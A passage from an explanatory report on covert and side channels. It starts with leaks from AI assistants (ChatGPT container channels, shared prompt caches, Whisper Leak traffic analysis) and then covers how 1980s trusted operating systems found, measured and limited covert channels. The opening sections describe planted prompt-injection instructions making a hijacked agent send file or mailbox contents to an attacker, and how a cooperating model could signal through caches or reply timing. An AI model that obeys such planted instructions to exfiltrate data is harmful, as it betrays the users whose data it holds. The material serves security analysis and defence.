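OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for organisations on 13 February 2026 and finished fixing the name lookups a week later, so the mode may have been available for a few days before the fix was complete. The mode still allows ChatGPT to work on uploaded files, which suggests that the container remained available. Nobody has published evidence on whether lookups from the container could leave OpenAI's network during that week.

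The mode's limits on apps might have prevented the Gmail demonstration without closing the package service channel. An agent can read an uploaded file without an app, so if a locked-down container could reach the same package service, planted instructions could in principle have made the agent send the file's contents to another account.

### Shared prompt caches

Both of Check Point's channels needed a hijacked model to send the data. Information can also leak from ordinary use, because one customer's activity may affect how quickly a provider responds to another customer.

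A language model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first word. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so providers save the intermediate results in a prompt cache and reuse them when a new prompt starts with that text. This saves money and makes the answer start sooner. If different customers share the cache, an answer that starts quickly suggests that somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

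Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers had this problem. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. For each provider, the researchers collected two sets of response times. One came from prompts whose opening text they had already sent, which a cache should speed up, and the other came from new prompts. They then tested the hypothesis

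H<sub>0</sub>: D<sub>hit</sub> = D<sub>miss</sub>,

which says that both sets of times follow the same distribution. If a statistical test rejected it, the provider was probably using a cache. To find out who shared the cache, they sent the first prompt from one account and measured the response from another, either in the same organisation or in a different one.

An audit of 17 providers found caching at eight. At seven of these, including OpenAI, unrelated customers shared a cache. The OpenAI model was not a chatbot but one that turns text into numbers for use in searches. The timings also indicated that this model processes text strictly from beginning to end, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

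An attacker can learn about the cache only by guessing how a prompt begins and seeing whether the answer comes back quickly. This could confirm that someone is using a particular document or a known set of instructions. It is a poor way to discover a long private message, unless the attacker can confirm a few words at a time and build up the rest. A cache that matches only large blocks of text makes that much harder, because every guess must get a whole block right.

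Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Separating caches in this way is a good compromise, since most of the savings from caching probably come from text that one organisation sends repeatedly. Colleagues may still share a cache, which matters if some of them are not supposed to know what others are working on. A provider could also delay its fast answers until they take as long as the slow ones, which would keep the saving in computation but lose the speed for users. Lampson's suggestion of slowing programs down to hide their activity has the same drawback.

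### The size and timing of encrypted replies

An observer on the network can learn something from a conversation without having an account. Assistants usually stream their replies a few words at a time so that the user can start reading. Encryption hides the words, but the observer can still see the size and arrival time of each piece of data.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that when an assistant sent each token separately, the size of the encrypted message revealed the token's length. Using a language model trained to guess text from these lengths, they accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 55 per cent. Providers could counter this by adding meaningless data to each message or by sending several tokens together.

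*Whisper Leak* (2025), by Microsoft's Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, tests whether an observer who cannot recover the words of a conversation can still infer its topic from the traffic. They chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic, wrote 100 versions of a question about it, and mixed these with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent the questions to 28 models, recorded the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to recognise the sensitive ones. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that accounts for both missed conversations and false alarms.

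A high score may still be useless for surveillance if the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering and a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated performance with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic. For many models, a classifier strict enough to raise no false alarms still found between 5 and 20 per cent of the real cases. That might satisfy a government looking for people to investigate, but someone who wanted to know what a particular person had asked on one occasion would usually learn nothing.

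The observer also has to be in the right place, such as at an internet provider or on the same Wi-Fi network, and has to choose the topic and train the classifier beforehand.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections by the time Microsoft publicised the attack in November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service added random text of varying length to the streamed data, which the user's software ignores, and Mistral did something similar. Microsoft considered the remaining risk on Azure too small to be practical. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and inserting dummy messages as defences. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Padding and dummy messages use more bandwidth, and batching makes the text appear less smoothly.

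*Whisper Leak* and the audit by Gu and colleagues both predate Lockdown Mode. OpenAI does not mention limits on the timing or size of replies in its description of the mode, so turning it on presumably does not change users' protection from these leaks.

### What a cooperating sender would change

The leaks through prompt caches and encrypted traffic are side channels, because nobody inside the system is trying to help the observer. If a hijacked model deliberately varied something the observer could measure, the same effect would become a covert channel.

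Side-channel experiments can greatly underestimate what a covert channel could do. The observer in *Whisper Leak* had to work out what replies about money laundering happen to look like, and could learn only the topic. A cooperating sender could agree with the receiver in advance on signals that are easy to tell apart, and use them to send any data in the model's context. The sender could also condense the data, so that even a slow signal could carry a name or a diagnosis.

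Noise would also offer less protection. Random padding may defeat an observer who sees each reply once, but a sender who knows about the padding can repeat the signal until the receiver is confident. The spy in Proctor and Neumann's example needed about eighteen readings. Separating the caches of different customers is a stronger defence, because one customer's response times then no longer depend on what is in another's cache, so repeating the signal would not help. Sending every reply at a constant size and pace would similarly protect network traffic, but it would considerably slow replies and increase bandwidth use.

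The receiver must still be able to take the measurements. A criminal who plants instructions in an email usually isn't on the victim's network and doesn't share a cache with the victim's employer. A dishonest colleague or a network operator might be better placed. No public report appears to describe a hijacked assistant that sent data through a prompt cache or the pattern of its encrypted replies. In Dongol's example of the approved email, the attacker needs neither network access nor a shared cache, because the reply whose timing reveals Alice's data goes to the attacker's inbox.

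## How analysts found covert channels in trusted operating systems

Outside researchers found the leaks in ChatGPT's containers one at a time, after people had begun using the product. Makers of high-security operating systems in the 1980s had to look for such leaks themselves, because the US Defense Department required a documented search before giving a system one of its top ratings. They used methods ranging from brainstorming to mathematical proof, and any of these methods could miss channels.

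### Multilevel systems and the 1985 criteria

The top ratings were for multilevel systems, which hold data at several levels of secrecy and serve some users who aren't allowed to see all of it. Every process (a running program) and every file has a level. A process may read files at its own level or below and write to files at its own level or above. These rules are meant to let information move up but not down, and a covert channel is a way to move it down despite them.

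The main threat was a Trojan horse. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin for developers of the Multics operating system, points out that people with fairly low clearances probably write most programs, even on secure systems. If someone with a high clearance runs a hostile program, it can read secret files but needs a covert channel to send them to its author.

The Defense Department first published its evaluation criteria in 1983 and adopted them as a standard in December 1985. The criteria rank systems in classes, and developers of systems in class B2 or higher had to search for covert channels. The table also includes Gligor's 1993 advice on where to look.

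| Class | What the criteria required | Where Gligor advises looking |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | A thorough search for storage channels | Manuals, the written design and the source code |
| B3 | A thorough search for all channels, including timing channels | The same, plus every independent source of timing, such as the processor |
| A1 | The same search as B3, with formal methods | The formal specification and the source code |

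Developers also had to measure or estimate each channel's capacity. The criteria did not prescribe a search method for B2 or B3, but Gligor rules out undocumented, ad hoc searches because evaluators must be able to repeat the search on test cases they choose.

Proctor and Neumann infer from the A1 requirement that the informal methods acceptable for the lower classes may miss some channels. They add that formal methods tend to miss timing channels. The criteria allowed A1 developers to look for timing channels informally.

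### A variable and the operations around it

Gligor represents a covert channel by three things:

⟨variable; PA<sub>high</sub>, PV<sub>low</sub>⟩

The variable is a value inside the trusted computing base. PA<sub>high</sub> is the set of operations that a high-level process can use to alter it, and PV<sub>low</sub> is the set that a low-level process can use to view it. An operation is a request that a program makes to the system, such as opening a file. The analyst has to find every combination of variable, PA<sub>high</sub> and PV<sub>low</sub> that gets around the mandatory policy. The search should also show where in the code developers could add delays, noise or monitoring. It has to cover hardware too, because processor instructions and registers can also carry signals.

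One of Gligor's examples is the Unix rule that a user can remove a directory (a folder) only if it is empty. Suppose a low-level user creates a high-level directory inside a low-level one. High-level processes can put files in the high-level directory, and the low-level user cannot see them. The low-level user is still allowed to try to remove the directory, because its entry is in the low-level directory. If the attempt fails, the user learns that the directory contains something.

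A high-level Trojan horse can therefore send one bit by controlling whether the directory is empty, a variable it alters by creating and deleting files. The low-level process views the variable by trying to remove the directory, and reads an error as 1 and success as 0. The channel is free of noise because the two processes can choose a directory that nothing else uses.

Multics did not have this channel because it let users remove a directory together with its contents, although this could presumably let a low-level user destroy high-level files. Unix could have adopted the same rule, but Gligor considers the change undesirable because existing programs might have depended on the old rule.

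### Searching by brainstorming

The Multics developers, who were aiming for a B2 rating, began by having several experts on the system's internals examine its mechanisms. Loepere writes that the experts were "sealed in a room", where each proposed ways to use a mechanism as a covert channel and the others explained "how stupid the ideas are". The group then investigated whether each idea on the resulting list worked, how easy it was to use and how fast it could leak information.

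Experts can think of channels that no manual covers. However, a list of their ideas does not show which mechanisms they overlooked, and another group might produce a different list.

A recollection on the website Multicians suggests a more systematic starting point, which is to list everything that processes share. It describes a demonstration in which text typed into one process soon appeared in another, with an occasional wrong character. The signal apparently travelled through page faults, which occur when a program needs data that the system has to fetch from disk. The writer concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel", because one process can notice when another's activity makes it wait.

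### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) turns that list into a table. The analyst first divides each shared resource into attributes, because one process may be able to see only a file's size and another only whether the file is locked. The analyst then lists the system's operations and marks R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one.

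The analyst can work from an English description, a formal specification or program code. In English, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate reading, while "set" and "replace" indicate modification. In code, an operation modifies whatever it assigns a new value to. It reads the values it uses in the assignment and in deciding whether to make it.

Kemmerer demonstrates the method on a small file system with eight operations. A process must lock a file before writing to it and open it before reading it. A file cannot be locked and open at the same time. The table shows three of the attributes, and the marks in brackets come from a later step.

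| Operation | Whether the file is locked | Who locked it | Who has it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to file | R | R | (R) |
| Read file | (R) | (R) | R |
| Lock file | R, M | (R), M | R |
| Unlock file | R, M | R | (R) |
| Open file | R | (R) | R, M |
| Close file | (R) | (R) | R, M |
| Check whether locked | R | (R) | (R) |
| Check whether open | (R) | (R) | R |

The later step is called transitive closure, and it finds indirect reading. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Another operation that reads only this list might still learn something about a password, depending on how the login operation updates it. The rule is:

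if p reads x, q modifies x, and q reads y, then mark p as reading y.

Here p and q are operations, and x and y are attributes. The analyst applies the rule until it adds no new marks. In the example, every operation ends up reading all three attributes, directly or indirectly.

The analyst can now discard attributes that no operation modifies, such as a file's fixed security class, because nobody can signal through them. For each attribute that remains, the analyst examines every operation that reads it and gives the result one of four labels.

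| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L | The two processes can already communicate legally | A process that may read the file could get a message from whoever locked it, because that process may write to the file |
| N | The receiver learns nothing useful | The process that unlocked the file is always the one that locked it |
| S | The sender and receiver are the same process | A process writing to the file learns that it locked the file itself |
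| P | There is a potential covert channel | A process cannot lock the file if another has it open |

Kemmerer labels 28 cases this way, and only four get a P. Those four involve two attributes, whether a file is locked and who has it open. For example, one process may be allowed only to read a file and another only to write to it. The reader can send a signal by opening the file or leaving it closed, and the writer receives it by trying to lock the file. In a multilevel system, the reader could be a high-level process and the writer a low-level one, so the signal would travel in the forbidden direction.

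A storage channel also needs a way for the two processes to start communicating and stay synchronized. Kemmerer writes that finding a way to do this "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed". The method still relies on the analyst for this step, but only for a short list of candidates.

Writers disagree about how well the matrix handles timing channels. The lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels*, from the University of Texas at Austin, state that it works only for storage channels. Gligor concludes that it applies to timing channels in principle but gives no specific help in finding them. Kemmerer's timing example, in which programs take turns on one processor, fits Gligor's conclusion. The matrix flags the attribute that records which process is running, but a process that reads this attribute can find only that it is running now. The analyst still has to think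 of using a clock to time the wait between turns.

Developers can apply the matrix before they build the system, when channels are easier to remove, and update it as they add detail. Kemmerer reports that the matrix revealed several channels in the design of a secure network component, and that the designers then changed the design to block or slow them.

Kemmerer does not claim that the method finds every channel, and the method assumes that only one process is active at a time. Some channels appear only in the finished code. In the English description of the example, any number of processes can have a file open, but a real system might have room to record only a fixed number. A process could then learn about others from the error it gets when the record is full.

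### What the manuals left out

A matrix is only as good as the system description it is based on. Gligor shows this with two matrices for three file-system variables in Secure Xenix, a high-security version of a Unix system. One was based on the Xenix reference manuals, while the other included the results of an automated analysis of Secure Xenix's source code.

The manuals missed about half of the operations relevant to one variable, a file's "mode", and a third of those relevant to another, the file table. For operations that the manuals did connect with the three variables, the code analysis added marks to more than half of the entries.

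This comparison covered three variables in one system and used a tool that Gligor had helped develop. Other manuals might give better or worse results. But a manual mainly explains how to use an operation, so there is little reason for it to list every internal value the operation affects. Anyone who analyses ChatGPT from its help pages faces the same problem. Gligor adds that manuals usually appear after the system is finished, when it may be too late to remove a channel.

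Analyzing source code reveals more channels but takes much more work. Applying one code-based method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. Code doesn't reveal every channel either, because some arise in the hardware.

### Tracing information through code

Several research groups built tools that automatically traced information through a specification or program. If a statement copies b into a, information flows from b to a. Information can also flow from a variable that isn't copied. In the statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c", the value of w depends on v, so w may reveal something about v.

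For each flow, the tool produces a condition that must hold if the system is secure. When information flows from b to a, the condition is

level(a) ≥ level(b).

If the analysts cannot prove the condition, they investigate the flow as a possible covert channel. This approach finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it analyses, but it also raises many false alarms. In Honeywell's secure SCOMP system, analysts could not prove 68 conditions, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

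Gligor traces the false alarms to the system's internal variables. An internal variable may handle secret data at one moment and public data at the next, whereas a file has a fixed level. A tool that assigns the variable a single level can report a flow that the system's access checks would prevent. The tool used on Secure Xenix avoided these errors by taking the checks into account. Part of it might need rebuilding for each new system, since systems implement their checks differently.

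### Proving that one user cannot affect another

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, start from the opposite end. They criticise flow analysis for producing many cases that cannot actually occur. Instead of asking where information might flow, they state which users must not affect which others and try to prove that the system obeys. This property is called noninterference. Gligor writes it for two processes as

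Y(w) = Y(w/X).

Here w is a sequence of inputs from any of the system's users, ending with one from Y, and Y(w) is the output Y gets in reply to that last input. The expression w/X is w with all of X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if the equation holds for every w. Y then sees exactly what it would have seen if X had done nothing, so X cannot have sent it any information.

The Unix directory fails this test. Let X be the high-level process and Y the low-level one, and let w consist of three inputs: Y creates the directory, X puts a file in it, and Y tries to remove it. Y gets an error. If we delete X's input, the directory is empty and Y removes it. Y's outputs differ in the two cases, so X interferes with Y.

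Although one sequence is enough to show interference, a proof of noninterference has to cover every sequence, however long. The unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer published in 1984, lets the analyst check single steps instead of whole sequences. Two states of the system are equivalent for Y if Y cannot tell them apart now or later, whatever inputs follow. X does not interfere with Y if and only if every input from X leaves the system in a state equivalent for Y to the one before.

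To apply the theorem, analysts usually give each internal variable a level and treat variables above Y's level as invisible to Y. They then have to prove three things:

- The replies Y gets depend only on variables that Y can see.
- Inputs from a higher-level process do not change those variables.
- Invisible variables never affect visible ones.

With the Unix directory, this proof fails whichever level the analyst assigns to the variable that records whether the directory is empty. If the variable is high-level, Y's error message depends on something Y should not see, and if it is low-level, X changes something Y can see. The analyst thus finds the channel through the failed proof.

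SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer did this work, says noninterference has been "quite successful" as a formal basis for military security policies. Applying it to a whole operating system was harder. Gligor thought manual proofs might be impractical for large systems, and in 1993 no automated tools could handle systems of that size. The method also needs a formal specification or source code. It works best for showing that trusted processes are isolated from each other, and less well for a kernel with many shared variables, where some interference is likely.

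Goguen and Meseguer assume that their model's outputs include all the information a user receives from the system. If an analyst counts only the content of replies as output, a system could satisfy the equation and still leak information through delays. The proof would cover those delays only if the outputs also included response times.

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the design of Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. They found covert channels and compared the strengths and weaknesses of the two methods. According to Gligor, their work shows what happens when analysts discover that a real operating system "does not quite attain" noninterference. Analysts must then decide which of the remaining channels matter.

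### Potential and real channels

Methods that examine a specification or code without running it produce a list of potential channels. Gligor counts a potential channel as real only if a sender and receiver could use it in some scenario on the running system. Some potential channels are not real because the conditions they require never occur together. In Unix, for example, reading and writing files use the same internal function. Some information flows in that function occur only during writing, so a process cannot use them by reading a file.

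In other cases, an operation changes the variable that a channel depends on, but not in a way the channel can use. Secure Xenix, for example, has a table with limited space for open files. One process can signal another by filling the table, so that the other process cannot open a file. Starting a new process also changes the table, because the system updates a count of how many processes are using each file. But this adds no entries, so it cannot help fill the table.

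An operation's effect can also depend on the system's current state. For example, creating a file reduces the number of free file records only if no file of that name exists. An analyst who overlooked this might expect a signal where there is none.

Analysts have to find these scenarios by hand. Gligor considers this manageable, because there are typically far fewer potential channels than information flows. However, failing to think of a scenario does not prove that none exists, and an attacker with more time or a better idea may find one.

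### Channels and flaws

Gligor says it is unresolved whether analysts can distinguish a covert channel from a flaw in how a system implements its policy. Under the guide's formal definition, every covert channel is such a flaw, though sometimes an unavoidable one. The distinction still mattered in practice because class B1 did not require a search for covert channels, and evaluators needed to know which leaks developers of B1 systems had to fix anyway. Gligor therefore proposes three categories.

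A fundamental channel appears in any operating system, however its designers implement the policy. Timing channels between processes that share a processor are the main example, and Gligor would not require B1 developers to deal with them. A specific channel appears only because of the way a particular system implements the policy, but its designers have a good reason for implementing it that way. The Unix directory is an example, since changing the rule could break existing programs. Gligor would have B1 developers handle specific channels the same way as developers of systems in the higher classes.

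An unjustifiable channel also comes from a particular design, but nobody can give a good reason for keeping it. Developers should remove it in any B-rated system. The writable properties in ChatGPT's package service probably belong in this category.

A justification can depend on how much the designers are willing to change. Proctor and Neumann argue that practical multilevel systems need not have covert channels. They propose distributed systems in which each processor handles only one security level, while specially designed disk drives and network devices serve several. Processes at different levels would then not share a processor, so Gligor's main example of a fundamental channel would not arise.

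## How covert channels were measured and limited

Developers of trusted systems could not remove every covert channel they found, because many came from something the system needed, such as a shared disk or an error message. Once they knew each channel's capacity, they could decide which to remove, which to slow down and which to leave alone.

### Capacity when symbols take different times

If a sender needs a hundredth of a second for each bit, the channel carries 100 bits per second. The calculation is harder when a 1 takes longer to send than a 0. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, solved this problem in the 1940s, and Gligor explains how Millen applied the solution to covert channels in 1989.

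Suppose a channel has n symbols that take times t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>n</sub>, and noise never corrupts them. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t units of time. A message that begins with symbol i leaves t − t<sub>i</sub> units for the rest, so

N(t) = N(t − t<sub>1</sub>) + N(t − t<sub>2</sub>) + … + N(t − t<sub>n</sub>).

For long messages, N(t) grows by a roughly constant factor, x, with each unit of time. Replacing N(t) with x<sup>t</sup> and dividing both sides by x<sup>t</sup> gives

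x<sup>−t<sub>1</sub></sup> + x<sup>−t<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + x<sup>−t<sub>n</sub></sup> = 1.

A sender who picks one of N(t) messages conveys log<sub>2</sub> N(t) bits in t units of time. Since N(t) grows like x<sup>t</sup>, the capacity per unit of time is

C = log<sub>2</sub> x.

Take a channel with two symbols, one lasting 1 unit and the other 2. It has one message that lasts 1 unit, two that last 2 units, three that last 3 and five that last 4, each number being the sum of the previous two. The equation is

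1/x + 1/x<sup>2</sup> = 1,

which gives x ≈ 1.618 and C ≈ 0.694 bits per unit. If a unit is 10 milliseconds, the capacity is about 69 bits per second.

A sender who used the two symbols equally often would need an average of 1.5 units per bit and achieve only 67 bits per second. To reach full capacity, the sender has to use the short symbol about 62 per cent of the time. Each symbol then conveys slightly less than one bit but takes less time on average.

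*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) shows that adding more symbols, with delays of 3 units, 4 units and so on, raises the capacity towards 1 bit per unit, or 100 bits per second in this example. An analyst who considers only two symbols could therefore underestimate the channel's capacity by almost a third.

In many real channels, the time for a symbol also depends on the previous one. If a sender signals 1 by filling a table and the table is already full, sending another 1 takes no work. Millen's method handles this with a separate equation for each state of the channel. With two states it gives

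N<sub>0</sub>(t) = N<sub>0</sub>(t − t<sub>00</sub>) + N<sub>1</sub>(t − t<sub>01</sub>)

N<sub>1</sub>(t) = N<sub>0</sub>(t − t<sub>10</sub>) + N<sub>1</sub>(t − t<sub>11</sub>).

N<sub>0</sub>(t) is the number of messages that start in state 0, and t<sub>01</sub> is the time needed to send a symbol that moves the channel from state 0 to state 1. The analyst substitutes multiples of x<sup>t</sup> as before and takes the largest x that satisfies both equations.

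### Tsai and Gligor's simpler formula

In 1988, Tsai and Gligor published an estimate that needs only averages:

B = b / (T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub> + 2T<sub>cs</sub>).

T<sub>s</sub> is the average time the sender takes to set the variable, and T<sub>r</sub> is the average time the receiver takes to read it and prepare for the next bit. T<sub>cs</sub> is the time the processor takes to switch between programs, which it does twice per bit. The factor b depends on the encoding and is usually 1.

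Gligor applies both methods to Secure Xenix running on an IBM PS/2 computer. One channel depends on whether a table of file records has room for the receiver to open a file. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2 and switching programs took 3. The averages are 3.05 milliseconds for setting and 12.1 for reading, so

B = 1,000 / (12.1 + 3.05 + 6) ≈ 47.3 bits per second.

Millen's method gives 47.6. Gligor reports that on Secure Xenix the two results differed by at most 20 per cent when a 0 and a 1 took about the same time to send.

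The two estimates can differ much more when 0 and 1 take unequal times to send, because Tsai and Gligor assume that the sender uses them equally often. Millen's method finds the mixture of 0s and 1s that gives the true maximum. Gligor also prefers it because the analyst must specify how the two programs would use the channel, which prevents misunderstandings about what to include in each time.

### What can change the result

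Other programs can interrupt the sender and receiver or change the variable they are using. Gligor cites an analysis in which this interference reduced the capacity of typical channels by up to 75 per cent. Analysts still had to assume that the machine was otherwise idle, because they wanted the maximum capacity and nobody could guarantee that the machine would always be busy.

Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity*, from 1987, shows how much depends on this assumption. In its example, any user's input flips a single switch, and one user tries to learn from the switch's position what another has done. If other users' inputs leave the switch where it was with probability q, each look at the switch conveys at most

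C = 1 + q log<sub>2</sub> q + (1 − q) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − q) bits.

If nobody else touches the switch, q is 1 and the channel carries one bit per look. If other users are equally likely to leave it in either position, q is 0.5 and the capacity is zero. Because the capacity depends on who else is using the machine, an attacker might wait until night, when other users have gone home, or control one of the other accounts.

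The capacity estimate also depends on which operations are timed. Gligor notes that between ten and forty operations could change or reveal a typical Unix channel variable, and analysts had to time the fastest ones that would work. For example, the operation that resizes a file is faster when enlarging it than when shrinking it, but only shrinking releases disk space. An analyst who used the faster time for a channel based on free disk space would overestimate its capacity, and might then slow the system down more than necessary.

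The results also depend on the hardware, including the processor, disk, cache and amount of memory. With less memory, a machine spends more time moving data to and from disk, which slows the channel. A channel that was slow enough to accept on one computer might therefore be too fast on a newer one. Developers had to record the configuration they tested so that evaluators could repeat the measurements.

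### Several channels at once

Attackers can use several channels together, changing several variables before handing over to the receiver, which saves switching time. Gligor suggests estimating the effect by setting the switching time to zero. This would raise the Secure Xenix channel's rate from 47 to about 66 bits per second.

A single operation may also reveal several variables. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, analyses file creation in Trusted Xenix, as Secure Xenix was later known. The operation makes three checks in a fixed order and stops at the first that fails. The receiver can therefore see four outcomes, one for a failure at each check and one for success. Four outcomes carry two bits, twice as much as a channel that uses only one of the variables.

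Three independent variables would have given eight outcomes and three bits. Here the checks are dependent, because a failure at the first one hides the other two. For N variables that an operation checks in sequence, Shieh gives

C = log<sub>2</sub> (N + 1) / T,

where T is the time for one complete transmission, provided that every transmission takes equally long.

A single variable can carry several bits if it can take many values. If a system numbers new processes consecutively, the sender can create several and the receiver can see how far the count has moved. Sending n bits this way takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 new processes, so longer messages soon become inefficient. Suppose each process takes 10 milliseconds to create and the rest of the exchange takes 50. If every message needs the maximum number of processes, the sender achieves about 17 bits per second with one bit at a time,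 25 with two or three bits, and 20 with four.

The 1985 criteria did not require developers to consider combinations of channels. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second, each slow enough to count as acceptable, would together carry 18 bits per second if an attacker could use them all at once. Gligor advises considering combinations anyway, at least when assessing the threat to a particular installation.

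### The thresholds of 1985

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the 1985 criteria, gives developers three thresholds. The table shows how long a channel at each threshold would take to leak each of three secrets.

| Capacity in bits per second | Meaning of the threshold | Six-digit login code | 128-bit encryption key | Megabyte of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Anything faster is "high" | 0.2 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours |
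| 1 | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 20 seconds | About 2 minutes | About 3 months |
| 0.1 | The system should be able to record the use of anything faster, where possible | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 21 minutes | About 2.5 years |

The highest threshold is based on the speed of many computer terminals of the time, about 100 bits per second. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed it. The threshold of 1 bit per second was chosen because every multilevel system had some slow channels built deep into its design, and slowing them further could make the system much worse for legitimate users. Recording a channel's use did not have this drawback, so the guideline recommends recording for channels as slow as one bit every ten seconds.

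These were recommendations, and a system could keep a channel faster than 1 bit per second if removing it would hurt performance too much. None of the reasons concerns the size or value of the secret. As the table shows, an acceptable channel could leak an encryption key in just over two minutes.

Gligor argues that nobody can choose sensible thresholds without knowing what the system will be used for. In one example, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, and a channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak up to 18 of them in an hour. Gligor considers this threat negligible because it affects less than 0.2 per cent of the images and because an attacker who kept going would probably be caught. Another system creates 64-bit keys that are valid for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in less than 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002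 bits per second.

The conclusion about the satellite images assumes that they are about equally valuable. If the attacker's program could recognise the few that mattered, 18 might be enough. The example still shows why one limit cannot suit every installation. Gligor recommends letting administrators adjust the delays that slow channels down.

### Removing a channel

Developers can remove a channel by taking away the feature behind it or by dividing the shared resource between security levels. Lampson's problem of the bill is fairly easy to solve this way, because the system can produce separate accounts for each level or give everyone the same fixed allowance, which leaves nothing to bill. Unix programs can also communicate through named objects, and giving each level its own set of names closes this channel and adds little overhead.

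Giving each level a fixed share of memory stops secret programs from signaling by using up memory that other programs need. But dividing memory this way is less efficient, because one level may run short while another has memory to spare.

Some hardware cannot be divided this way, because every program needs the same connection to memory. Gligor suggests dividing its use by time, so programs run simultaneously only if they have the same level. This works well when many programs at one level are waiting. If every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors are idle.

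### Slowing a channel down

A delay is least disruptive when legitimate users rarely experience it. Many channels depend on an error, such as the message that a table is full. Developers can delay only that error, which seldom occurs in normal use but is needed repeatedly by an attacker. Delays work less well for channels based on process numbers, because creating a process is routine and everyone would have to wait.

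Calculating the right delay requires care. Suppose developers want to slow the Secure Xenix channel from 47 bits per second to 1. By Tsai and Gligor's formula, the average bit must take 1,000 milliseconds instead of 21. Half the bits cause an error, so delaying each error by about 1,960 milliseconds appears to be enough.

However, a sender can adapt by causing errors only occasionally and encoding information in when they occur. Millen's method, applied to the same timings, gives a capacity of about 2.5 bits per second with this delay. Reducing the capacity to 1 bit per second would take a delay of about 6.3 seconds, more than three times as long.

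Developers also have to decide where in the code to put the delay. If they add it to each operation that users can call, they can set a different delay for each channel, but they might miss an operation, and it may be unclear at that point in the code which channel an error belongs to. A delay in the internal function that manages the resource applies to every operation, but it has to be long enough for the fastest channel, so it slows some operations unnecessarily.

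### Adding noise

Adding noise can limit a covert channel with almost no drawbacks. The channel based on process numbers typically carried between 10 and 500 bits per second. If the system assigns the numbers in random order, the receiver can no longer count how many processes the sender has created. Gligor considers the remaining capacity negligible, and programs rarely depend on the value of their process number.

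Noise can harm legitimate users as much as attackers. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses a database with copies at several security levels. An update to the lowest level succeeds only if every user holding a copy agrees, so a hostile high-level program can signal by agreeing or refusing. The system can add noise by making the other users refuse at random, but this also makes legitimate updates fail.

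If each of 13 other users has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest user then needs nearly five attempts on average to make an update. At 20 per cent, the capacity is about 0.03 bits and the honest user needs about 28 attempts.

The best-known use of noise was in the VAX security kernel, which Digital Equipment Corporation designed to meet the requirements for class A1. On a computer with several processors, a program could send data by flooding the bus, the shared connection to memory, or leaving it free. A program on another processor could read the data by timing its own memory requests. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

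Wei-Ming Hu of Digital responded in 1991 with fuzzy time, a set of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. The kernel removes precise clocks. It also holds back events that could serve as clocks, such as the completion of a disk operation, and delivers them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver can no longer measure a signal that lasts 1 millisecond, and the sender does not know when the receiver's clock will tick.

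According to Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (1993), Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced the bus-contention channel to less than 10 bits per second, while processor performance on benchmarks fell by 5 to 6 per cent. That is a large reduction for a small loss of performance, but a channel of 10 bits per second could still leak a 128-bit key in about 13 seconds.

Gray also notes that the figure came from the developers' own attempts to use the channel. This shows that the capacity is at least the rate they achieved, but a cleverer attacker might do better. Both Hu and Gray failed to calculate the true capacity. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, predicts a channel of roughly 50 bits per second in a model of such a system, or one bit per 20-millisecond interval. Trostle suggests closing or reducing the channel by measures such as redesigning the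 scheduler, which decides when each program runs.

Fuzzy time has other drawbacks that the benchmarks may not show. Programs that control machinery may need an accurate clock, and programs that use the disk heavily may respond more slowly. The system also needs many random numbers, and the VAX developers accepted lower-quality ones to get enough. An attacker who could predict these numbers would regain much of the channel's capacity.

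Gray proposes a method whose effect is easier to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, the system randomly chooses one of two modes for sharing the bus. In the secure mode, each processor has fixed time slots, so the channel carries nothing. In the ordinary mode, the processors compete for the bus. The channel's capacity is just under 700 bits per second if the bus is always in the ordinary mode, and falls almost in proportion to the time spent in the secure mode.

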